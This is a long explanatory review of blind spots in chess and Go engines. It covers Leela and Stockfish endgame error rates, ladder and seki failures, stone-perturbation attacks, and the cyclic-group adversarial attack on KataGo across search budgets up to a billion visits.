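The worst case that Haque and colleagues followed is a position with queen and rook against queen. White's king is in check, and White can win by blocking with the rook, Re5, or by moving the king to d4. The other three king moves only draw. The search chose Re5 for the first 36 visits, then switched to Kd6 and later to Kc6, both of which draw. It didn't choose a winning move again, this time Kd4, until after 80,187 visits. A search of 36 visits therefore gave a better move than one of 80,000, which Haque and colleagues call a local case of minimax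 pathology.

Only a few positions were searched beyond 1,600 visits. In each case described, the search eventually found a winning move, after 2,700, about 12,000 and just over 80,000 visits.

### Stockfish and Leela side by side

Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29.0 in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023). They used 17 endgames with three to five pieces and sampled 1% of the five-piece positions. In all the five-piece endgames, Black has a single pawn against two white pieces.

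The researchers set both programs to an Elo of 2850, the highest rating that Stockfish's strength setting offered. *PAWN* rates Stockfish 18 at 3692, so the setting probably weakened Stockfish and may have caused some of its errors. The study also refers to Stockfish's "raw policy", although Stockfish has no policy prior. The term presumably refers to the move Stockfish chose with little or no search.

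Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's figures were 1.32% and 1.07%. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish and draws for Leela, but individual endgames vary widely. In queen against rook, for example, Stockfish misplayed 9.6% of the draws and under 1% of the wins, but in queen and bishop against pawn it misplayed 0.08% of the draws and 0.4% of the wins. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endgames, and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones.

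The researchers then gave both programs a search budget of 400 positions and tested them on four sets of endgames: wins and draws with rook against pawn, draws with queen against rook, and wins with rook against rook. They chose these sets because the programs' results had differed by a statistically significant amount. With search, both programs made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela was still ahead. The researchers published these results only as a chart. The budget was tiny for Stockfish, which can evaluate 400 positions in less than a millisecond.

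Sadmine and colleagues also looked at won positions where Black has only a king and a pawn, and tested whether the error rate depended on White attacking the pawn. A human player would usually take a pawn under attack. In most endgames, mistakes were rarer when the pawn was attacked. With rook against pawn, their figures imply that Stockfish went wrong in about 1.2% of the positions where the pawn was under attack and 4.5% of those where it was safe.

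With queen and rook against pawn, Stockfish's pattern reversed. The pawn was under attack in 57.5% of the positions Stockfish played correctly and in 87% of those it got wrong, which implies an error rate of about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was safe. Leela's pattern did not reverse. Sadmine and colleagues call Stockfish's result "a cause for concern", though Stockfish still chose correctly in more than 99% of these positions.

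This is the closest either study comes to showing a blind spot, because the errors cluster around a feature plainly visible on the board. But the study records moves, so it doesn't show whether Stockfish's evaluations were wrong in the same direction. The researchers didn't run the 400-position search on this endgame, so it is unknown whether a little search removes the problem.

### What is known about newer versions

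These error counts are for old versions of both programs. Leela 0.27 ran with networks from 2021 or earlier, and Stockfish 15.1 dates from 2022. No one seems to have published the same counts for versions from 2025 or 2026.

*Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) relays the closest recent measurement, a match reported on the Stockfish project's wiki. Stockfish 17.1 played 50,000 fast games against a copy of itself that could look up every position with up to six pieces in tablebases. The version without tablebases scored 49.82%, a deficit of 1.26 ± 1.46 Elo, so the difference could be due to chance.

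This suggests that Stockfish's own search now handles most simple endgames well enough that access to the exact answers hardly changes its results. It doesn't show that the errors are gone, because looking up positions takes time, which may cancel part of the benefit, and many games are effectively over before six pieces remain. One forum member also wondered whether the openings had affected the outcome, since they gave one side a large advantage.

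The only evidence on the value is opinion. Blass (2026), in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, writes that Stockfish often evaluates drawn endgames as 0.00 even without tablebases. He sees this as a drawback against weaker opponents, because identical scores don't steer Stockfish toward the draws that are hardest to defend.

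## Ladders, surprise moves and seki in Go

No tablebase covers the full 19×19 board, so researchers can't count errors in Go the way the Alberta group did in chess. Most of what they know about these errors comes from patterns that programs repeatedly misjudge. Wang and colleagues list the main ones in an appendix based largely on conversations with KataGo's author. They single out cyclic groups, the subject of the next section, because top programs misjudge them even with very large searches. Ordinary amounts of search didn't remove most of the other weaknesses either, and the KataGo project dealt with several of them by hand.

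### Ladders

A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. The defender extends a stone that is in atari, giving it a second liberty. The attacker fills one of the two liberties to put the stones back in atari, and the defender extends again at a right angle. This pair of moves repeats one point further along the diagonal. At each turn the defender has only one move that avoids capture, and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. If the zigzag reaches the edge of the board or more of the attacker's stones, the defender loses the whole chain. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, the chain escapes and the attacker is left with a long line of weak stones to defend.

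A ladder can decide the game, and its outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. The largest network in Wu's paper should be able to relate points that far apart, since it has 20 blocks, most of them with two layers that combine information from adjacent points. But it also has to compute whether the zigzag would hit the distant stone, and moving that stone by one line can reverse the answer. Self-play games probably contain few failed ladders, since strong players seldom play them out.

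*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero. The program learned ladder moves slowly over about 20 million self-play games and never fully mastered them. An early version beat four top professionals 20–0 using about 80,000 visits per move, but its value estimate dropped suddenly in some of those games. The paper attributes these drops to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't hold it. Wang and colleagues report that ladder errors are most common early in training and with little search, but still occur with thousands of visits per move.

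Two studies tested whether trained networks represent ladders internally. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested how well a simple classifier could predict, from a network's internal activity, which Go terms human commentators had used about a position. Of the four board patterns tested, ladders were by far the hardest to predict. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a more direct test, using more than 1.6 million ladders from online games. The researchers froze a trained network, added one small output, and trained only that output to predict whether the defender would escape, so it could succeed only if the network already held the relevant information. The results agreed with Tian and colleagues' finding that AlphaZero-type programs struggle to recognise ladders fully.

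### Why an almost unbranching line costs many visits

Search has trouble with ladders even though they offer only one sensible move per turn, first because they are long. Facebook AI (2019) describes ladders as requiring players to look 30 or more moves ahead, and each visit adds only one position to the tree. Search therefore needs at least 40 visits to follow a 40-ply ladder to its end, even if every visit goes straight down it.

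Most visits don't follow a long ladder to its end. No rule limits the search to the one sensible move at each turn, so it spends some visits on alternatives at every ply. If visits followed the policy prior, and the right move had a prior of 0.9 at each turn, about 1.5% of them would reach the fortieth ply (0.9^40), so the search would need roughly 70 visits to get there. With a prior of 0.8 it would need about 7,500, and with 0.7 about 1.6 million.

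These figures are only a rough guide. A move that loses the chain at once usually gets a low value, so the search returns more visits to the ladder. But if the network wrongly predicts that the defender will be caught, running away gets a low value from the start and receives fewer visits than its prior alone would give it.

The program also has to judge ladders throughout the tree, including in positions it visits only once or twice. With so few visits it cannot read 40 plies ahead, so it must rely on the network.

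KataGo gets around this by reading ladders before the network runs. Wu's network receives 18 board-sized grids of yes-or-no information. Three of them mark the stones that a ladder can capture, one each for the current position and the positions one and two turns earlier. A fourth marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. For every position the network evaluates, ordinary code fills in these four grids by running a small search. The search considers only ladder moves, so it can follow the zigzag to its end with little computation.

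Wang and colleagues regard the ladder problem as solved in KataGo, but add that hand-coding a fix can't work for a flaw that nobody knows about or that is too hard to code. Wu measured the value of KataGo's Go-specific inputs and a few related optimisations by training a version without them, which was 161 Elo weaker after the same amount of training. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from ladders.

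AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program, had hand-made ladder inputs before KataGo did. AlphaZero dropped them to learn from the rules alone. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's ladders as an example of something this kind of training fails to teach.

### Liberties, openings and long runs of forced replies

Programs occasionally miss that either player can capture a very large group on the next move, even when an intermediate player would see it. KataGo reduces this problem with three more inputs, which mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Some openings, especially variations of a corner sequence called the Flying Dagger, require an unusual move at a critical moment. The KataGo project added many of these variations to the program's training. Wang and colleagues noted in 2023 that other programs still played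 some of them badly.

Mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board, usually needs no such fix. The strategy occasionally wins, but a long game gives the program many chances to find a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

Wang and colleagues also constructed a position that is easy for people and hard for KataGo. Black has several disconnected columns of stones. Whenever White plays between two of them, Black must connect those two immediately. If White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any unconnected pair. Following this rule, Black eventually joins all the columns, surrounds a large white group and wins. Yet when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

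They conjecture that Black fails because it needs a long run of correct replies and a single miss loses the game. The chance of missing any one reply could be small. If Black needed ten correct replies and missed each with probability 0.05, it would lose about 40% of the games. This resembles the tree with exactly one winning move, where errors grew with depth instead of cancelling.

### AlphaGo and move 78

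AlphaGo had separate networks for the policy prior and the value. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move, number 78, in the middle of the board. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. If this figure was the policy prior, as seems likely, the search may hardly have considered the move in advance. In the earlier calculation, a move with a prior of 0.0001 got its first visit only after four million other visits.

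DeepMind's head, Hassabis, writes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game and that commentators saw its reply, move 79, as a mistake. According to his figures, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the value network estimated AlphaGo's winning chances at around 70% at move 79, and the estimate "dived" at move 87. The error therefore lasted about eight plies, and AlphaGo could no longer save the game by the time the estimate fell. It resigned after 180 moves.

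The value may not have been wrong yet when Lee played move 78. Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the match, reviewed the game afterwards and became convinced that the move didn't work. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that it still prompted a fatal mistake. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo was still ahead after move 78, and its 70% estimate became badly wrong only after it replied.

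The low prior of move 78 can't fully explain that reply, because the prior stopped mattering once Lee had played the move. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that the policy network hadn't guided the search precisely enough to the correct continuation. In June 2016 he said that the team had patched the weakness and that the program would now keep its advantage after move 78. Nobody has shown that more thinking time would have been enough without the patch. Hassabis's figures describe only the value network, so they don't show when the search's average began to fall.

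Game five shows how hard it is to spot such an error from outside. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let one of its groups die, which looked like another blunder. Fan, in *Challenge Match*, checked the program's data, found that its estimated winning chance had barely changed, and concluded that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". The estimate passed 70% ten moves later, and AlphaGo won. The high estimate seems to have been reasonable this time, although in game four it had also stayed high through an apparent disaster and been wrong.

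### One or two irrelevant stones

Networks also give a prior of almost zero to the winning move in some of the problems that Go players collect for their brilliant solutions. Most people miss those moves too. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked instead for mistakes that an amateur could recognise.

They took positions from real games and added one stone, or one of each colour, in territory that already clearly belonged to one player. They used KataGo, with 800 visits per move, as a reference to check that the added stones barely changed the winning chances. The attack succeeded if the program under test handled the original position well but made a large error in the altered one. A move counted as a large error if it lowered the winning chance by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

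In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing at E1. After Lan and colleagues added two irrelevant stones, KataGo with 50 visits saved four black stones at E11 instead. The prior for E1 was so low that 50 visits were too few to reveal how good the move was.

The researchers tested KataGo at five search budgets on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. The table shows the percentage of games in which they found at least one successful attack:

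| Visits | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

A very short search made KataGo's moves easier to attack. One-stone attacks succeeded in 84% of games without search and in all games at five visits, probably because the search starts to rely on the value estimate, which was easier to fool than the prior. Most of the improvement came between 25 and 50 visits, when the success rate of one-stone attacks fell from 79% to 21%.

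These percentages are the share of games in which the attack succeeded on at least one altered position, not the chance of a mistake in a typical position. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. At 50 visits, the attack on KataGo's moves tried about 90,000 positions per game, compared with about 3,300 at five visits. Even an evaluator with purely scattered errors would make some large ones among so many positions, and a modest search would remove many of them. The falling success rate therefore isn't good evidence that search repairs a blind spot.

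The remaining mistakes were also less obvious. Three amateur players reviewed a sample of 100 attacks. They recognised all the wrong moves that networks had chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. Lan and colleagues show one such mistake at 100 visits. Their tests on KataGo stopped at 50 visits, about an eightieth of the superhuman setting of 4,096. The reference program used 800 visits, but the researchers gave it the best move from the original position as a hint, so its results don't show what a larger search would do.

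Some of these errors share a cause. KataGo's network receives the locations of the last five moves, and the added stones appeared as the most recent of these. In the example above, when the researchers made a white move at E3 the last move instead, even the network without search chose E1. They then averaged the priors from two versions of the same position, with the moves in different orders. This cut the success rate of attacks on move choice from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Averaging without any search protected better than 25 visits did.

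Wang and colleagues object that these positions imply an unrealistic move history. The objection has some force given the reliance on recent moves, since no sensible game would contain the added moves at that point. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into such positions. The trained adversaries in the next section must reach their winning positions through actual play.

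### Seki and pairs of safe groups

Two opposing groups are in seki, or mutual life, when they share their last liberties and neither can safely attack the other. A player who fills a shared liberty puts their own group in atari and loses it. Both players therefore leave the area alone, and both groups survive.

In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on seki. Most used MCTS without a neural network. They evaluated each new position by finishing the game from it many times with fast, partly random moves and averaging the results. If these simulations keep filling shared liberties, they kill groups that should live, and running more of them repeats the error.

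The test had 33 positions on a 9×9 board, each with White to play and at least one winning move, which could be a pass. Huang and Müller doubled the number of simulations seven times, from 1,000 to 128,000, but this helped only slightly overall. Fuego, whose simulations contained no knowledge of seki, failed about half the positions. Zen and Steenvreter, which had a lot of Go knowledge built in, solved all 33 at their best settings. Only Aya improved much with search, from 27 correct answers to 32.

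Their other test was based on a common failing in Fuego. In a 2010 game against a professional, Fuego estimated its winning chances at close to 50% for thirty moves after its opponent considered the game decided. White had two groups that could easily live with competent play, but Fuego's simulations often killed one of them. If each group survives in 60% of simulations and the outcomes are independent, both survive in only 36%, so Fuego would rate the position as better for Black even though White is certain to win with correct play.

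Huang and Müller built 15 positions of this kind, all lost for Black. The correct estimate of Black's chances was therefore 0, but most programs gave values between 0.3 and 0.5. Fuego's estimate stayed above 0.3 in every position, even with 128,000 simulations. They also made two easier versions of each position, each with one white group so solid that even careless play wouldn't kill it. In these versions, search could often settle the one remaining fight.

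Two fights are much harder than one because the search has to combine them in one tree. If each fight alone takes 1,000 lines of play to settle, settling both could take up to a million, since any line in one can occur alongside any line in the other. Zen solved most of the two-group positions, by far the best result. Its programmers described its simulations as slow and rich in Go knowledge.

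## Cyclic groups in Go and KataGo at up to a billion visits

A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. KataGo's network tends to rate large rings as safe even when the opponent can capture them whole. Such rings are rare in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness by training a second program purely to beat KataGo. Its first method relied on passing, and after they blocked that, it found the ring attack. They then measured how often the attack won while KataGo searched with between one and ten million visits per move, and tested a few individual positions at a billion.

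### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

The program trained to attack is the adversary, and KataGo is the victim. The victim is frozen, meaning its network stays the same throughout. The adversary can run the victim's network on any position but can't read the network's weights. During a game, it can only place stones or pass.

Ordinary self-play would have trained the adversary to play like KataGo, so Wang and colleagues made two changes. The adversary played all its games against the victim and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search also used both networks. On its own turns, it followed the usual selection rule with its own network, and on the victim's turns, it drew a move at random from the victim's policy prior. The search therefore plans against the replies KataGo's network is likely to choose, rather than the best replies as in minimax, and can find lines that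 depend on KataGo making a mistake.

Drawing the victim's moves from the prior ignores the victim's search. The researchers also built a version that runs a full search for the victim at each of its turns. This version models the victim much better, but it multiplies the compute by the victim's search budget.

A new network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo and learns slowly from those losses. The adversary therefore started against early, weak KataGo networks and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, the researchers gave that network more visits in steps, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its network had 6 blocks, compared with the victim's 40. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

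In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind developed a very similar method to measure a player's weakness, defined as how much it would lose to its ideal opponent. Finding that opponent requires working through the whole game tree, so they trained an approximate one instead. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary learning problem, which a program can tackle using a search with access to that policy. In small games such as Leduc poker, where the exact answer is known, the method usually came close to it.

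They also ran it against a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits was somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human, so those results did not show whether it could also beat a clearly superhuman program.

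### The early-passing trick

The first adversary secured one corner and let KataGo take the rest of the board, apart from a few scattered stones. KataGo then passed. The adversary also passed, ending the game, and won on points.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. The games used standard computer Go rules, which leave such stones on the board unless their capture is certain and give no points for an empty area that touches both colours. KataGo's huge territory therefore counted for very little. It had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off the options that make it pass its turn as a human would.

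KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games played without search. After its last move, its network always gave it a winning chance above 99.5% and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points. Wang and colleagues think the network misjudged these positions because they look nothing like those in its self-play games.

A small amount of search removed the problem. The adversary won every game when KataGo used no search, 15.3% of games at 8 visits, and none at 32 visits or more. This is probably because the end of the game was only two plies away. Once KataGo has passed, the adversary can end the game by passing too, so even a small search soon reaches the final position, where KataGo has lost.

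The 15.3% figure overstates how much search helped, though, because this adversary assumed that KataGo didn't search. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search, it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits and 8% at 16. Most of the apparent improvement at 8 visits therefore came from the adversary failing to predict KataGo's moves. By 32 visits, neither version of the adversary could win.

The researchers then blocked the trick with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost every game against this patched version. But the patch made KataGo play worse in seki, where the right move is often to pass. The patched program had to fill a shared liberty instead and lost its stones, and one later adversary learned to set up such positions.

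### One game with a ring

Wang and colleagues trained their second adversary against the patched KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

1. White, the adversary, opened badly. Before move 10 KataGo put its own winning chances above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began a small, square group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards was dead.
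2. White otherwise stayed close to the edges, and Black took the centre. Black's stones surrounded the small white group and eventually linked up with each other, completing the ring.
3. From move 74, White used its apparently dead stones to help surround the ring. This took more than a hundred moves. Black had many chances to interfere but often played elsewhere, possibly because the area already looked secure.
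4. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. Black missed it, White played move 189, and the ring could no longer escape. The game went on for another 109 moves without changing the outcome.

The ring was vulnerable because White had stones on both sides of it. It couldn't make two eyes in time, so it needed to capture some of the surrounding stones or connect to another black group.

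The adversary wins or loses by large margins because it gives up most of the board to get its one capture. In eight sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo used ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The attack won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. According to *Human games*, another page on the site, a novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked at about beginner level.

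### What happens to KataGo's estimate

In games it lost this way, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared the error in its predictions at 4,096 visits with the error in ordinary self-play games. In the lost games, the error stayed well above that baseline until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

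In one game the estimate swung up and down several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

A shared error should produce this pattern. The value drops only once the search reaches the capture often enough, and by then Black usually cannot prevent the capture.

### Why the network overrates rings

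To check that the ring itself caused the error, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones in each position. The edits broke the ring but did not change the best moves, the liberties or the fate of each group. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the original and edited positions very differently, which makes this an unusually well-defined blind spot.

The researchers also looked inside the network, which has about 40 main layers with 256 channels each. Each channel holds one number for every point on the board. When they compared a position containing a ring with its edited version, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with one later trained on rings. As a control, they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels showed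 nothing unusual.

The evidence for layer 26 comes from a handful of positions. The comparison with the retrained network also showed marked differences from about layer 21, so the error may start before layer 26 and become most visible there. Altering those channels to see whether the evaluation changed would have been a stronger test, but the study did not include one.

In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an article about the attack, KataGo's author, David Wu, gives his fullest explanation of how such an error could arise. KataGo uses a convolutional network, so information about distant stones mostly has to travel from point to point, one layer at a time. Wu thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

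This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a row of stones with five liberties, adding the count from a stone's left, the count from its right and its own liberties gives five at every stone. If the row closes into a ring, a count can travel all the way round and return to the stone where it started. The same liberties are then added again, and the total becomes ten, then fifteen, so a group that is about to run out of liberties appears to have plenty.

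To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. That is harder to learn, and self-play rarely required it. Wu estimates that large rings which aren't safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common and cause no trouble.

The article questions whether this explanation is complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his account, since those problems contain no large ring. In the positions he tried, the error also disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, and it made no difference whether the ring's liberties were inside or outside. He checked three other Go programs by hand (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo) and found the same massive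 misjudgement.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general picture, which attributes the weakness to the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings in training. The scarcity of rings has held up better as an explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that cyclic attacks also beat a Go network built as a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on convolutions. Convolutions therefore can't be necessary for the weakness, although they may still explain the form it takes in KataGo.

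### Win rates from no search to ten million visits

The early-passing trick stopped working at 32 visits. The ring attack was still winning most games at ten million, as the results from Wang and colleagues show:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
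| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

When the unpatched KataGo's search increased about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, its share of wins rose from 2.7% to 28%. That gain is real, but the difference between the results at one million and ten million visits could be chance, because each comes from only 50 games. The usual 95% ranges for the attacker's win rate would be about 69% to 91% at one million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million.

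To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers ran the largest search on 1,024 parallel threads. Using so many threads tends to weaken a search with a fixed number of visits, so the same search on fewer threads might have won somewhat more often.

### Whether the falling win rate shows repair

A lower win rate for the adversary doesn't prove that KataGo evaluated rings better. Wang and colleagues list three other possible causes. The adversary models KataGo as a program that doesn't search, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. More search also makes KataGo's play less like the play the adversary trained against. Finally, KataGo may build fewer rings when it searches more, without evaluating them any better.

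There is good evidence for the first cause. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, the adversary had trapped a ring and had a forced win, but made a mistake that let the ring escape. When the researchers gave the adversary a better model of KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all five positions. Simulating 10 visits for KataGo was enough in two of them, while the hardest took 100,000. If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

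The third cause seems less important, at least with small searches. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and KataGo had built a complete or nearly complete ring in all of them. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway to tidy up the position. KataGo could therefore win without having corrected its evaluation.

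Pelrine's own games avoid the first two problems, since he learned the attack from game records and played without computer help. *Human games* reports that he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. (Leela Zero is a Go program, separate from the chess program Leela.) He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot then available on the public server, and beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. These results don't give a win rate for each search budget, but they show that a large search can fail against someone who isn't simulating KataGo.

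### Ten positions at six search budgets

In a cleaner test, Wang and colleagues changed only the number of visits. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and Pelrine picked the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They searched those positions with more visits and recorded which move KataGo ranked first. Some moves were neither right nor wrong because they only postponed the decision, for instance by making a threat that the opponent had to answer.

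The researchers also tested six positions from other games, where the adversary captured the ring just three moves after KataGo's last chance. The table shows how many of the positions fell into each category:

| Visits | Ten positions: right | Postponed | Wrong | Six short captures: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
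| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

KataGo still got only one short capture wrong at 500,000 visits. It also got that one wrong at a million, but solved it at 2.5 million and ten million. Search can therefore correct KataGo's move in a ring position, and often does so within a number of visits that a patient user could wait for.

The result in the top row follows from the selection, since the positions came from games that KataGo lost at that setting. The ten positions were also chosen by hand, partly because they had a clear right and wrong move, so they may not be typical. Repeated searches don't always agree either. In one position, KataGo chose the right move at 50,000 visits, a postponing move at 100,000 and the right move again at 250,000. Still, a rise from none to eight is hard to explain by chance alone.

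A more important limit is that these positions came from an adversary that was still in training and had so far faced opponents with at most 256 visits. The test also did not measure KataGo's estimate of the position, so it shows only that deeper search corrected the move.

### Five positions at a billion visits

Positions from games against the finished adversary, which had trained against searches of up to 131,072 visits, were harder for KataGo. Wang and colleagues randomly chose five games that KataGo had lost to this adversary while using a million visits per move. In each game, they again found the last position from which KataGo could have won. With a billion visits to choose a move, KataGo chose a losing one in all five positions.

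The paper describes a billion visits as about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. But five positions are too few to show that a search this large never works. If a billion visits solved 45% of such positions, five failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. The sample also contains only positions that a million visits had already got wrong.

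To find out why the later positions were harder, the researchers compared 25 games that the older adversary had won against small searches with 25 that the finished adversary had won against searches of ten million visits. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the ring until its capture. The average was 6.36 in the first set and 8.36 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Six captures in the first set took three moves, while every capture in the second took at least five.

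### Why a short capture can need so many visits

Eight moves isn't deep for a search of this size. In the chess endgame with racing pawns, Leela corrected its move after about 2,700 visits, although the deciding check was 15 plies away. But most of the moves leading to that check were natural for both sides, whereas in the ring positions the network gives little weight to the moves that matter.

KataGo's search must find how White captures the ring before it can identify the need to defend it. Until then, the saving move is one of many that seem to keep the game won. White's capturing moves look equally pointless because the network predicts that the ring will survive them. They probably start with low priors and have no high value to attract further visits.

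If each capturing move has a prior of 0.01 and all of White's moves look about equally bad, the search spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. In a capture that takes three moves after Black's mistake, White plays two of them, so about one visit in 10,000 follows the whole line (0.01²). A seven-move capture has four white moves, so about one visit in 100 million follows it. A nine-move capture has five, which lowers the rate to about one in ten billion, and a search of a billion visits would most likely never reach the end of it.

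Wang and colleagues don't report the priors, so 0.01 is only an illustration, and real searches would deviate from it once one line began to look better than another. But it shows how two extra moves could multiply the necessary search by a hundred. It also fits the results reasonably well, since KataGo solved all six three-move captures within 2.5 million visits but didn't solve the later positions even with a billion.

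### Search as a defence

Wang and colleagues make two claims about search that seem to conflict. In the main text, they write that "search is not a practical defense against the attack". In an appendix, they write that search does "substantially improve robustness" and call it a practical tool for doing so.

The two verdicts are compatible if the first is about an adversary that can keep training and the second is about a fixed set of errors. Search corrected the errors in most of the positions that the adversary produced before it had finished training. Further training against larger searches then led the adversary to positions where the capture took longer. It then won 72% of its games against an opponent with a search budget 76 times larger than any it had faced in training.

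The history of the attack shows the same selection. About 220 million steps into training, the adversary used a different method, in which it got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by stones in atari, and captured the group when KataGo did not detect the danger. The group was usually not a ring, and KataGo could often have saved it until the last move. This method consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against it at 4,096 visits. The adversary switched mainly to rings by about 270 million steps, but it still did poorly against search until nearly 500 million, when its captures began to take more moves.

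Search did increase the computation needed to exploit the weakness. The early-passing adversary, which beat KataGo playing without search, needed 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. An adversary that won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits needed 7.6%, although part of that increase was due to the passing patch. Timbers and colleagues argue that the computation needed to exploit a player is a useful measure of its strength, because a player who loses only to one very clever line is better than one who always resigns, even if a perfect opponent would beat both every time.

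However, the defender's ten million visits per move take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, while the adversary uses only 600 visits. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits, which is strong evidence that more search isn't enough to withstand this attack in an actual game.

The five failures at a billion visits add less to that case than one might expect from such a large search. Wang and colleagues didn't test the finished adversary's positions at increasing search budgets, as they had with the earlier positions, so it is unknown how much search would correct the failures.

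## Go networks retrained or redesigned against cyclic attacks

The KataGo network that lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits had few large rings in its training data. Wu has deliberately included them since December 2022, and other researchers have also retrained or redesigned Go networks to resist ring attacks. Once training has partly corrected the evaluator, search helps more against attacks the network has trained on, and a few hundred visits remove most of the remaining losses. Against new versions of the ring attack, extra search still reduces losses about as slowly as before.

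### KataGo's training on ring positions

Wu starts some of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack is already under way, so the network learns from how those games end. According to Tseng and colleagues, the first such positions imitated the original attack and were used in 0.08% of games. Players on online servers then found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as the project added positions containing them.

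Adversarial training worked very well against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary.

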